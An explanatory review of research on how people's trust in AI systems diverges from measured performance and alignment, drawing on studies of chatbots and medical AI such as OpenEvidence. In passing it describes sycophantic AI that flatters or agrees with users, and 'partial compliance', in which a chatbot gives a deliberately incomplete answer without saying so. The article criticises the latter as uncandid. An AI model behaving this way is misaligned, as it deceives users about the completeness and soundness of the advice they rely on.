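# Perceived and measured alignment in decisions to deploy AI

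## What are perceived and measured alignment, and how can they differ?

An AI system's alignment is how reliably it does what its developers, its users and the people it affects can legitimately want. Nobody can observe this directly, so people deciding whether to use a system rely on substitutes. Perceived alignment is how safe, honest and well-intentioned the system seems to the person judging it. Measured alignment is what tests, audits, trials and monitoring show about whether it behaves safely and as intended. A system can do well on one and badly on the other.

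Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions after they go home from surgery. The hospital is the deployer, the person or organisation that puts an AI system to use, as distinct from the company that built it. At the vendors' demonstrations, the purchasing committee sees fluent, kindly worded answers with references, and recognises one of the company names. Each of these is a trust cue, a feature from which people infer trustworthiness. The committee could also have a nurse put two hundred questions from the hospital's own files to each product and count how often the answer would lead a patient with an infected wound to stay at home. That would be a local evaluation, a test on the deployer's own data or cases. If the committee then had more confidence in the products that gave fewer such answers, it would have calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how well the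 system performs.

### Behaviour, measurement, impression and use

The chatbot's actual behaviour is everything it will do across all its conversations with patients, most of which have not happened yet. Its measured behaviour is a sample, such as its answers to the nurse's two hundred questions, which may not represent the rest. Its perceived trustworthiness is a belief that committee members hold. Relying on it is an act, such as the hospital signing a contract or a patient following the chatbot's advice.

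These can diverge at every step. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) argues that engineers may be able to build a safe and reliable system but "cannot program trust", because trust is an inference that people draw from limited information. People can therefore trust a system more or less than it deserves. Their stated trust can also differ from their behaviour. Some people report that they trust a system but do not use it, for instance when the risk looks high. In a cross-cultural study that the paper discusses, people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet revised their judgements by a similar amount after advice from either. Measuring only stated trust would have underestimated the AI's influence.

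### From a system's properties to a judgement

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a person forms an opinion of an AI system. It presents the trustworthiness assessment model, adapted from psychological theories of how people judge one another's personalities. The model begins with system characteristics, which are facts about the system such as its accuracy on a particular dataset, its training data, its interface and the company behind it.

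Whether the system is trustworthy depends on each judge's standards as well as on those facts. Schlicker and colleagues compare these standards to a list of requirements, and actual trustworthiness is the degree to which the facts meet the list. A diagnostic tool with 85% accuracy may be trustworthy for a novice who would do worse alone, but not for an expert who wants 95%. Two people with the same standard can also get different results. In one example from Schlicker and colleagues, both want a skin-cancer classifier that is right 90% of the time, but it is right 95% of the time on light skin and 80% on dark skin, so it meets their standard only on light skin. A product therefore has no single level of trustworthiness until someone decides whose requirements count. For the hospital's chatbot, they must include the patients' requirements, which the purchasing committee may never have written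 down.

Nobody observes a system's actual trustworthiness, so people infer it from cues, and this inference can fail in four ways. First, a cue may have little or no relevance. Performance on the task is relevant and brand popularity much less so, while a humanlike manner may reveal nothing, because a designer can give one to any system. Second, a relevant cue may be unavailable, as when users have no access to information about the training data. Third, people may miss an available cue because the hyperlink to it is faint or they are short of time. Fourth, they may notice a relevant cue but give it the wrong weight. Schlicker and colleagues cite research in which a few personal experiences with a system influenced lay people more than the results of large-scale testing did.

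In this model a test result is one cue among many. A failure rate from a good trial may be the most relevant cue a buyer can get, but it changes the buyer's judgement only if the buyer sees it, understands it and gives it weight. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) found a case where people seem not to have given such evidence weight. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine investing an inheritance of €100,000 through an adviser. Average trust was 3.16 out of 5 for an automated adviser with no quality assurance, 3.06 for one with a certificate and 3.04 for one with a mathematical proof of correct functioning. Neither trust nor the sum invested differed significantly among the three, although people who read about the proof felt they understood the adviser better. The money was imaginary, so real investors might behave differently.

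After assessing the cues, a person believes that the system meets some requirements and fails others, and is unsure about the rest. Schlicker and colleagues define trust as the willingness to be vulnerable despite these failures and unknowns, and people who are trusting by temperament need fewer requirements to be met. Whether they then act depends on the stakes. A committee member may trust the chatbot and still vote against it because one bad answer could kill someone. People may also act as if they trust a product because they are short of time or are doing what everyone else does, so adoption figures alone cannot show that the product persuaded anybody.

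Schlicker and colleagues also separate an accurate judgement from a justified one. If a committee studies everything a vendor supplies and buys a chatbot whose failures were left out of that material, its judgement is justified but wrong. The remedy is fuller disclosure by the vendor rather than better training for the committee. They think the phrase "calibrated trust" blurs this difference, and they note that researchers have used it for a match between perceived and actual trustworthiness, for a match between trust and a property such as accuracy, and for the habit of accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. They also object that it is unclear how a degree of trust could match a degree of accuracy. This is a fair objection to matching absolute levels, but it has less force against comparisons between products, since the product that fails less deserves more trust, whatever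 the right level is. Researchers can also compare one feature at a time. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), a study of how students and staff see their university's own chatbot and ChatGPT, applies the model to features such as privacy and hallucinations, which are false or invented statements that an AI system presents as fact.

### How researchers measure perception

Researchers usually assess perception with questionnaires. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* (Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues, 2025) presents one called the PT-LLM-8 for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Respondents think of the model they use most and score eight endings to the sentence "I trust my primary LLM will…" from 0 to 10. The endings concern factual accuracy, care of personal data, fairness, avoidance of harmful content, performance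 across topics, clear explanations, use of feedback to correct errors, and compliance with the law. Among 752 users in the UK, performance across topics had the highest average score, 7.9, and care of personal data had the lowest, 5.9.

The eight scores were correlated. In the half of the sample used to explore the scale's structure, a single dimension accounted for 64% of the variance, so the eight answers are closer to one general impression than to eight separate findings. Users can catch factual errors but cannot see how a company stores data, so they probably answer questions about data storage from a general feeling about the product. Scores were also higher among people who said the model helped them more in their personal lives. The sample is favourable to the models, because the researchers excluded people who neither used a model often nor relied on it much.

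The PT-LLM-8's topics come, with one change, from TrustLLM, a framework whose developers tested 16 models on more than 30 datasets. Researchers could therefore compare a model's test results for truthfulness or privacy with its users' ratings on the same topics, but Yankouskaya and colleagues collected only the ratings.

*The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) measures trust more narrowly, in a single piece of advice that a person has just read. Five of its statements express trust ("I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice") and five express distrust ("I think following the AI's advice could pose health risks"). Each of 385 people in the UK read a description of a patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, a non-urgent appointment and self-care. They then read advice from an AI model,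 chose again and filled in the questionnaire.

The advice contradicted the first choice of 146 participants, which let the researchers see who switched. Trust correlated with switching at 0.35 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), which accounts for about 12% of the variation in who followed the advice. For an older, general-purpose trust questionnaire, the correlation was 0.24. Switching is a crude measure of reliance, since people can also delay or look for a second opinion. Kopka and colleagues recommend recording behaviour alongside trust wherever possible. In the investment experiment, Tausch and colleagues found a somewhat stronger correlation of 0.46 between trust and the sum people handed over. None of these correlations takes into account whether the advice was good.

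### Why trust and accuracy are only stand-ins

Most studies of how people see AI systems measure trust or general trustworthiness, neither of which is quite the same as perceived alignment. A person can trust an assistant to be competent and still not want what it does. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that handles a teacher's email. A student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The assistant has seen the teacher refuse such requests before and sends a polite refusal, but the teacher would not have refused in so serious a case.

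Their questionnaire has 13 statements. Eight concern whether the system seems to understand what matters to the user, and five concern whether its actions reflect that. Scores on the two parts correlated with an established measure of trust in automation at about 0.60 and 0.64, so trust scores partly predict perceived alignment but leave more than half of the variation unexplained. The questionnaire dates from October 2026, so earlier studies could not use it. It also covers only the rater's own values. A hospital manager might rate a chatbot highly because it reduces phone calls from patients, which may not be what the patients want.

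Accuracy, too, is only a partial substitute for measured alignment. Everett and colleagues distinguish performance trust, which concerns whether a system works, from moral trust, which concerns whether it is ethical and sincere, and point out that a highly capable system can also be deceptive. A chatbot might answer 95% of medical exam questions correctly and still agree with a patient who wants to stop a course of antibiotics early. An exam score would not reveal this kind of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Accuracy still matters to alignment, because nobody can legitimately want wrong medical advice. A study that compares trust with accuracy or rates of harm therefore provides evidence about part of the gap between perceived and measured alignment.

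### Who decides

Before a patient uses a hospital's chatbot, several other people have judged it. The designers publish accuracy figures, a certification body issues a label, and the hospital's chief executive gives a speech in favour. Schlicker and colleagues call these secondary cues, while primary cues come from the system itself. Each secondary cue reflects its author's standards and usually leaves something out. A designer may report overall accuracy but omit recall, the share of true cases that the system catches, and a certifier who relies on the designer's figures will not have it either. Some secondary cues are dishonest, like the fraudulent data in the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

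How much a person depends on secondary cues varies with the kind of decision. Individual users choose for themselves, see the answers directly and can stop at any time, but often cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Professionals such as doctors and lawyers act on behalf of someone else and can check answers against their own knowledge, but they have to judge each output. If the documented error rate is 5%, they must decide whether the answer on the screen is one of the errors. An organisation decides once for thousands of people, and those who sign the contract may never use the product. Organisations depend heavily on secondary cues, and their standards include cost, profit and staff satisfaction. They are also the ones with the money and bargaining power to demand documents and run a local evaluation. Evidence about one kind of decider transfers poorly to another. For example, the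 385 people in the TAIGHA study may resemble patients with a question about symptoms, but they were not deciding how to spend a hospital's budget.

### An invented example

Suppose the hospital's committee rates how much it trusts each of three products, and a trial then measures how often each one fails. The figures here are invented.

| Product | Trust rating (out of 10) | Rank by trust | Failures per 100 uses | Rank by safety |
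|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.5 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

A rank correlation measures how closely the two orders agree, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. The ranks differ by 2 for product A and by 1 each for B and C. The squares of these differences add up to 6, so the standard formula gives 1 − (6 × 6) / (3 × (3² − 1)) = −0.5. A committee that follows its impression buys A, which fails 600 times over 10,000 uses. B would have failed 200 times, 400 fewer.

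The correlation by itself proves little with only three products, because a random ordering of the safety ranks would give −0.5 or lower half the time. It also doesn't determine the number of extra failures, which depends on the failure rate of the product the committee likes best. If A had failed in 3% of uses, B in 2% and C in 6%, the correlation would have been +0.5, and choosing A would still have led to 100 extra failures. If A had failed in 2%, B in 6% and C in 3%, the correlation would also have been +0.5, but choosing A would have led to no extra failures.

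The figure of 400 also doesn't distinguish serious failures from minor ones. If A's failures were mostly wrong visiting hours and B's were missed infections, the committee could have good reason to buy A after all. To know this, it would need a description of what the testers counted as a failure, as well as the percentages.

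## Which features make an AI system seem trustworthy?

Researchers who study trust cues usually change one feature of an AI system's answers and ask people how much they trust them. If trust rises, the feature matters to people. Researchers can tell whether it also misleads people only if some of the answers are wrong and they know which. Some experiments on chatbots meet this condition and others hold accuracy constant, which is one reason their results can seem to conflict.

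### Length and fluency

A longer explanation makes people more confident in an answer, even when it does not help them judge whether the answer is correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 native English speakers in the United States each review 40 answers that a language model gave to exam and trivia questions. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old. Participants read the model's explanation and estimated the probability that its answer was correct.

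For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the length and stated confidence of the explanations, with three levels of each. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest style gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Each question appeared about equally often in every style, so answers with longer explanations were no more likely to be correct.

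Participants rated answers as more likely to be correct when the explanations were longer. The Bayes factor for long against short explanations was 25, which means the data were 25 times as likely if length had an effect than if it had none. For short explanations against none, the factor was above 100. The additional text did not help participants tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, participants gave the correct one the higher probability 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference between 54% and 57% was too small to count as an effect in either direction.

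Participants also overestimated how often the models got the exam questions right. The choice of questions may explain part of this. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions across the full range of model confidence, and the two models tested on them got only 50% and 55% right, so anyone who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have been too confident. The result about length does not have this problem, because the same questions appeared at every length.

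Fluency is harder to study by itself, since almost every current chatbot writes fluently. It probably affects trust most when people read quickly. For *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh and interviewed four of them. One, an undergraduate in modern languages, liked ChatGPT's prose at first but later thought it "sounds great if you skim it" and had little content.

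### Confident wording and disclaimers

In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the confidence an explanation expressed had an even clearer effect. Participants gave the lowest probabilities to answers that began "I am not sure", higher ones after "I am somewhat sure" and the highest after "I am sure", with Bayes factors above 100 for every model. Confident wording is therefore a useful cue when it matches the model's real chances of being right, but dangerous if the model uses it indiscriminately.

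*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), a more recent experiment, found that tone had almost no effect on trust. In it, 115 people, most of them in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, rated 15 chatbot replies about chest pain, rashes, headaches with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's high fever. Ten replies were accurate and five were not. Eight sounded confident and seven tentative, and seven carried a disclaimer. People trusted the inaccurate replies 2.0 points less than the accurate ones on a seven-point scale, a very large difference.

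Participants also rated how confident each reply sounded. Averaging the scores Denecke and Gabarron publish for each reply gives 5.4 out of 7 for accurate replies with a confident tone and 5.3 for accurate replies with a tentative one. The inaccurate replies averaged 4.0, although three of the five had a confident tone. Participants seem to have rated replies as more confident when they agreed with the advice.

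This is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot only has to sound confident, but the design is weak. An AI system wrote the replies, and the researchers judged their accuracy without asking a clinician. Accuracy, tone and disclaimers did not vary independently, and everyone read the replies in the same order. The researchers also did not check whether readers noticed the difference in tone. One of the "tentative" replies attributes a headache with disturbed vision to "probably just eye strain or dehydration", which is reassuring despite the hedge. An explicit statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" is much harder to overlook. People may react to a plain admission of doubt but miss a single "probably", although some participants wrote that such words had lowered their confidence in the advice.

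Showing an AI system's doubt visually also lowers trust. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a preregistered experiment (one whose plan of analysis is published before the data are collected) with 4,927 adults, a representative sample of the US population. Participants read answers that Google's AI had generated to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Some saw colours marking the passages in which the model had high or low confidence. This highlighting lowered trust, and lowered it further when it marked only the low-confidence passages.

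Li and Aral conclude that showing a model's confidence reduces trust whether that confidence is high or low. Their design does not fully support this, because everyone who saw confidence highlighting saw some low-confidence passages. They also made the highlighting independent of the quality of the information, so the experiment cannot show whether people became more suspicious of the lower-quality information. It does show that developers who display a model's uncertainty should expect people to trust the product less than an identical one without that display.

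Disclaimers are the easiest way to admit that a system may be wrong, but they have little effect. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues gave 508 people information from a chatbot about nanoparticles in sunscreen, and warned some of them that its training data were uncertain. The warning had no significant effect on how trustworthy the chatbot seemed, which depended mainly on people's existing attitudes. In Denecke and Gabarron's experiment, the share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% across replies with a disclaimer, and varied about as widely across replies without one. This is to be expected, because a disclaimer that appears under every answer doesn't help people tell which answers are wrong.

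### Warmth and politeness

People seem to trust a chatbot more for its competence than for its warmth. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people, averaging 21 years old, held more than 2,000 conversations with a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.0. They talked about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For 58 of them, hidden instructions set the chatbot's warmth and its competence, which included coherence, to a minimal, medium or maximal level, in all nine combinations.

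Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while the same change in warmth raised it by 0.6. Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, by 1.3 points, but competence had no significant effect on how human it seemed. For the other 57 participants, the instructions varied empathy. Trust rose by about half a point when the chatbot showed that it understood the user's feelings, and did not change when it appeared to share them.

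These results are somewhat reassuring, because people did not trust a friendly chatbot that made no sense. But few companies sell a chatbot with minimal competence, and the choice among commercial products is probably closer to a choice between the medium and maximal levels. Between those levels, competence added only 0.3 points, and the researchers detected no effect of warmth. Also, a "competent" chatbot was one instructed to appear capable, and every outcome was a rating by the participants. The explanations that Steyvers and colleagues used were coherent too, but roughly half of the exam answers they supported were wrong.

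More personality is not always better. Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Vibe Check*, asked 150 people to plan a trip with one of three versions of an assistant, which expressed its personality weakly, moderately or strongly. People trusted the moderate version most. It scored significantly higher than the weak version on all six of the study's measures, but significantly higher than the strong one only on perceived intelligence and likeability. The instructions changed five personality traits at once, including conscientiousness and emotional stability, so friendliness may not explain the result. Both of these experiments used a prompt to set the chatbot's manner, whereas training a model to be warm may also change other aspects of its behavior.

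People seem to judge an AI system's politeness separately from its other virtues. In *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 123 American users in December 2024 about trust, fairness and risk. Answers about fairness fell into two clusters, one about accuracy, neutrality, honesty and ethics, and the other about politeness and the absence of improper remarks. A respondent could consider chatbots courteous without considering them fair, though most agreed that they were both.

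The respondents in that survey thought a chatbot was unlikely to produce harmful output, and rated misinformation and unhelpful answers as the most likely problems. On average, they neither trusted nor distrusted chatbots. Tolsdorf and colleagues asked only about risks that a user can see in an answer, such as stereotypes, threats or falsehoods, and left out malicious use and effects on society. They also did not measure how often chatbots produce such answers, so the survey cannot show whether respondents underestimated the risks.

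### How a system refuses

Refusals are one of the few safety measures that ordinary users encounter directly, and users mostly dislike them. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports 3,840 ratings from 480 people in the US. Each participant was given a request and a motive to imagine. For example, the motive for requesting classic jokes was either to compile a coffee-table book as a humorist or to use the jokes against particular groups. The chatbot then refused flatly, refused with a reason, suggested a safer topic, complied partially or answered in full.

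Participants preferred the full answer whichever motive they had to imagine. Among the other replies, they liked partial compliance best, and it lowered their opinion of the chatbot less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The motive had a negligible effect on the ratings, which depended most on whether the reply matched what the participant expected. The reply also predicted what participants thought the chatbot ought to have done, even after the researchers controlled for motive.

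On its face, this means a system can seem better to its user by helping with something it should have refused. But the experiment exaggerates the danger somewhat. The participants were only playing a part, the requests were worded neutrally, and the researchers had checked that no reply contained anything harmful. Someone who sees a chatbot tell a few old jokes has little reason to be alarmed, whatever motive they are pretending to have. People might judge a chatbot that explained how to make a weapon quite differently.

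Partial compliance deserves more suspicion than Zheng and colleagues give it. They define it as a reply that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, without disclosing that anything has been withheld. They recommend it as a way to keep users safe and satisfied. But a person with a legitimate question may think they have the whole answer, whereas a flat refusal would have sent them to look elsewhere. Users rate partial compliance more highly than other kinds of refusal even though it is the least candid, and its lack of candour would raise its score in a satisfaction survey.

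### Citations and other people's approval

A citation can raise trust in an AI system's answer just by being there, even though readers could look it up. Li and Aral added links to sources to some of the answers in their experiment. Some links were valid, and others were broken or invented. The links raised trust and made people more willing to share the answer with a friend, and it made no difference whether the links were real. The effect was larger among people without a college degree and among those who had never worked in technology.

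Links increased trust on average across the nine questions, but the increase was significant for only three of them: whether AI will replace jobs, whether civilian oversight of the police affects crime, and how governments fight inflation. It was not significant for the questions about vaccines, healthcare, gun control, immigration, taxes or climate change. The answers stayed the same, and only the quality of the links varied. The experiment therefore shows that people failed to notice fake sources, but it does not test whether fake sources make them believe false statements.

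In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted a commercial chatbot's answers more when they included citations, even random ones. The chatbot answered participants' questions live, with zero, one or five citations. Trust was lower among participants who opened the citations to check them. Checking may have lowered their trust, but people who were already suspicious may also have been more likely to check.

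The Edinburgh students knew about this weakness. They trusted ChatGPT least for entertainment and citations. Even so, trust in its citations was the best single predictor of a student's overall trust in it. Bouyzourn and Birch read this as automation bias, the habit of assuming a machine is right. Another reading is that students who trust a tool for its worst task trust it for everything.

Other users' approval affects trust much as citations do. Li and Aral told participants that a certain percentage of users had found an answer helpful, but chose the number at random from either 65–95% or 5–35%. The low percentages reduced trust compared with the high ones on seven of the nine questions. An explanation of how the AI search worked, taken from Google's own text, had no effect on trust on average, though it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI.

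### Names, brands and quality labels

Labeling a product "AI" often lowers trust in it. Li and Aral presented the same text to some participants as an ordinary search result, and these participants trusted it more than those who believed AI had generated it. This finding is less secure than the one on links, because it was the only main result whose significance changed in a further statistical check.

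In a preregistered experiment with 1,502 American adults, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed participants health advice attributed to a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" described as trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. Participants found the human nurse's advice more credible than that of either AI system. Those who were sceptical of medicine saw the AI nurse as more competent, and the human nurse as less competent, than other participants did, so an AI label may appeal to them.

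The content of the advice mattered as much as the named source, and sometimes more. Some participants read commonsense advice, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Others read accurate but surprising advice, such as treating acid reflux when the details of the case made a heart attack unlikely. Participants rated the surprising advice as less credible, and the difference was larger for chest pain than for a question about diet. Landrum and colleagues excluded anyone who could not say which source had given the advice, so the label's effect could be even weaker in ordinary use, where people may not notice it.

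Company names can inspire trust in people who have never used the product. According to *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), 54% of people who had heard of ChatGPT but never used it placed it among their three most trusted platforms. For Google's Gemini, the figure was 60%. These people probably trusted the platforms because they recognised the names of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's Claude, by contrast, had a better reputation among its users than among everyone else. People tend to use products they already like, so this difference does not prove that non-users underrate Claude.

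In the Edinburgh survey, by contrast, students' views of ChatGPT's expertise and ethical risks were the strongest predictors of trust, while reputation and human-likeness had no significant effect. But all the students were rating the same famous product, and two-thirds of them studied computer science. Even if differing views of ChatGPT's reputation don't explain differences in the students' trust, they might still have trusted an unknown company's chatbot less.

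In a preregistered experiment for *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. Each product had a made-up logo so that real brands' reputations wouldn't influence the results. Some products had an advertising slogan, and some had a traffic-light label, which Pfeuffer described as a summary of how well the product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI.

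People's trust in the products, acceptance of them and intention to use them all rose as the label went from red to yellow to green. They would also pay more for a product with a better label. Slogans had no effect on trust, with or without a label. The label did not change what people thought of the brand when they saw its logo again, at least within one session.

People trusted products without a label about as much as products with a yellow one. They apparently assume that a system they know nothing about is average, so if labels are voluntary, makers of bad systems benefit from omitting them. Pfeuffer assigned the colours at random and set no thresholds for them, so the experiment shows that people believe labels but doesn't test whether real labels would be reliable.

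In the investment experiment by Tausch and colleagues, by contrast, neither a certificate nor a mathematical proof raised trust. One reason for the difference may be that Pfeuffer's participants saw all three colours in quick succession, which makes the differences between them easy to notice. Pfeuffer also points out a weakness of certificates that a product either has or lacks. If a product has none, buyers may assume that nobody has assessed it yet and think no worse of it.

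Reading general background about AI seems to do little for people's trust in it. In *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025) had 280 Italians each read one of three texts: a history of AI, an account of its technical abilities or, as a control, a recipe for tiramisu. The participants then rated six imaginary AI systems. Neither text about AI changed trust significantly. On a seven-point scale, willingness to follow a system's advice averaged 4.3 after the history, 4.5 after the technical text and 4.3 after the recipe. What the system was used for mattered far more. People trusted AI most in insurance, somewhat less in medicine and least in personal relationships. Chen (2025) concludes from several other studies that messages about language models may shape both what people believe about the models and how they rely on the models'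 answers. The texts in the Italian study may have been too general to have that effect.

### When people can detect errors

The experiments agree more about which cues affect trust than about how well people can judge a reply's accuracy without them. Denecke and Gabarron's participants judged accuracy fairly well. On average, 75% agreed that an accurate reply was accurate, and only 23% said the same of an inaccurate one, though the second figure varied widely between replies.

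| Inaccurate advice about | Called it inaccurate | Neutral | Called it accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | 77% | 12% | 11% |
| Child with high fever | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Rash | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| Chest pain | 42% | 31% | 27% |
| Headache with disturbed vision | 42% | 23% | 36% |

Lay people appear to judge health advice by how plausible it sounds, which helps only when the truth is plausible and the errors are not. When Denecke and Gabarron tested whether people could spot bad advice, participants did best on heartburn and worst on chest pain and headache. These results do not fit their suggestion that bad advice is easier to spot when the symptom is well known to be dangerous. The wording is a better explanation for at least some of the difference. The reply about heartburn told people to "just ignore it" and claimed that heartburn is never dangerous, which is sweeping enough to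 invite disbelief. The reply about the headache recommended rest and water, which sounds like what a sensible friend would say. Landrum and colleagues also found people judging by plausibility, in their case marking down correct advice because it surprised them.

Even with this fairly good performance, people would be poor at screening replies from a good product. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 replies, 50 of them wrong, and people judge them at the average rates in this experiment. They would reject 29 of the wrong replies and accept 11. They would also reject about 129 of the 950 correct replies, so four-fifths of the replies they rejected would be correct. That share would rise as the system's errors became rarer.

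Steyvers and colleagues found that participants were much less able to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, participants who read the models' ordinary explanations gave the correct answer a higher probability of being right only 59% or 60% of the time. The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, were higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time. On the exam questions, participants could also choose their own answer after reading the model's, and they chose the same one in 82% of cases. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right in 39% of those cases.

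The difference in topics explains part of the gap between the two experiments. Most adults know something about fever and heartburn, but few can answer professional exam questions. Doctors reading medical advice know more still. The errors also differed. Denecke and Gabarron instructed an AI system to produce inaccurate replies, while Steyvers and colleagues used mistakes that models had made without such instructions, along with the models' explanations supporting them. Users encounter the second kind, so the 59% is probably closer to what happens with unfamiliar topics.

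People who lack the knowledge to judge an answer can sometimes test it. The Edinburgh students trusted ChatGPT most for summarising and writing code, and a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. One student, a postgraduate in biomedical AI, had begun to trust it for gathering information, but then he looked up its references and found they did not exist. Students who felt they understood how language models work trusted ChatGPT a little less than the others did (3.1 against 3.4 out of 5).

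Trust can also discourage people from checking answers, which makes misplaced trust harder to correct. In Li and Aral's experiment, people who reported more trust in the AI's answers clicked on more results and spent less time examining them. Frequent users trust chatbots more in both the Edinburgh survey and the one by Tolsdorf and colleagues, but neither survey can show whether they learned from experience that the answers are good or use chatbots often because they trusted them to begin with.

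Users have trouble noticing sycophancy because a flattering answer feels like a good one. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 2,610 people used a sycophantic AI system. Some of them saw a label disclosing the sycophancy, which lowered their trust in the system's morals by 0.18 standard deviations and their trust in its performance by 0.11, both small effects. A stronger label that also described the impact of sycophancy had about the same effect. People who saw a label felt just as well understood as those who didn't, and the system's advice influenced them almost as much.

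## Do doctors and patients choose medical AI by how well it performs?

Patients can hardly choose medical AI by how well it performs, because they have trouble recognising bad medical advice. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, a study led from MIT, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people without medical expertise to evaluate answers to health questions. Doctors on an online health platform wrote some of the answers, and a language model wrote the rest. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into high and low accuracy.

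Participants could not reliably tell the doctors' answers from the model's. They rated the model's accurate answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and its inaccurate ones about as highly as the doctors'. They were also about as willing to follow the model's inaccurate answers as the doctors' answers, even though some of the inaccurate ones were potentially harmful or would have led people to seek unnecessary care.

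People were much warier of the inaccurate replies in Denecke and Gabarron's experiment, but those replies were deliberately inaccurate, whereas Shekar and colleagues used errors that a model made when it was simply answering the question. The participants only said what they would do, and people with real symptoms might be more careful.

Doctors should be better than patients at choosing medical AI by performance, since they can compare its answers with what they already know. The best case for checking whether they do is OpenEvidence, a chatbot for health professionals that searches medical literature and answers with citations.

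### The growth of OpenEvidence

In October 2026, Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published an analysis in the medical journal *JAMA* of about 271 million questions that 952,008 US clinicians had sent to OpenEvidence since January 2024. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 by June 2026, according to the summary in Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). Iamedicale's *OpenEvidence* (2026) reports that about 90% of users return the next month. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses content to the company. These ties matter less for a count of users than they would for a judgement of quality, which the study does not make.

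A third of physicians' questions were about treatment and management, and only 14% were about diagnosis. Clinicians also often asked about matters outside their own specialty, with the share of such questions ranging from 35% in the lowest specialty to 88% in emergency medicine. Jena, quoted in Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, called this one of the two main findings. It makes sense for doctors to look up what they don't know, but that is also where they are least able to spot a mistake.

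Most of this growth came before there was much evidence about the product. A systematic review, *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, found only eleven peer-reviewed evaluations up to January 2026, all limited in scope or confined to niche fields. By then the company was reporting that over 40% of US physicians used OpenEvidence daily. The larger comparisons with other AI systems appeared in June and July 2026, when it already had about 700,000 monthly users, so they cannot have influenced those users' decisions to start.

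OpenEvidence also drew far more web searches than some rivals early on. *Public Interest in an AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Tool* found that it accounted for 98.7% of searches for three AI reference tools between January 2021 and June 2025; the other two were DynaMed AI and ClinicalKey AI. Individual doctors seem to have driven much of the uptake of medical AI. Bagla and colleagues (2026) found that two-thirds of the hospital physicians they surveyed had adopted AI without institutional oversight.

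"I don't see the benchmarks really playing a role among doctors," the company's founder, Daniel Nadler, told Palmer (2026) in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* He was responding to a study in which his product did badly, so he has an interest in saying this, but the dates support him.

### Two comparisons with opposite results

That study began as *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which compared three general-purpose models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, a chatbot from the owner of a long-established clinical reference work. On 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which is modelled on the US medical licensing exam, GPT-5 got 96.2% right, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. On 500 prompts from HealthBench, which OpenAI developed to test answers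 against physicians' criteria, GPT-5 scored 97.0%, OpenEvidence 74.3% and UpToDate 75.2%.

The reviewers for *Nature Medicine* raised serious objections, which the journal published in a *Peer Review File*. An OpenAI model had graded the answers to OpenAI's benchmark, and another OpenAI model had come first. Both sets of questions were public, so the general-purpose models might have been trained on them. The researchers had typed questions into the clinical tools' websites but queried the general-purpose models through an API, a direct connection for software. Hidden instructions or length limits on the websites could have affected the answers. One reviewer pointed out that the study did not examine harmful recommendations.

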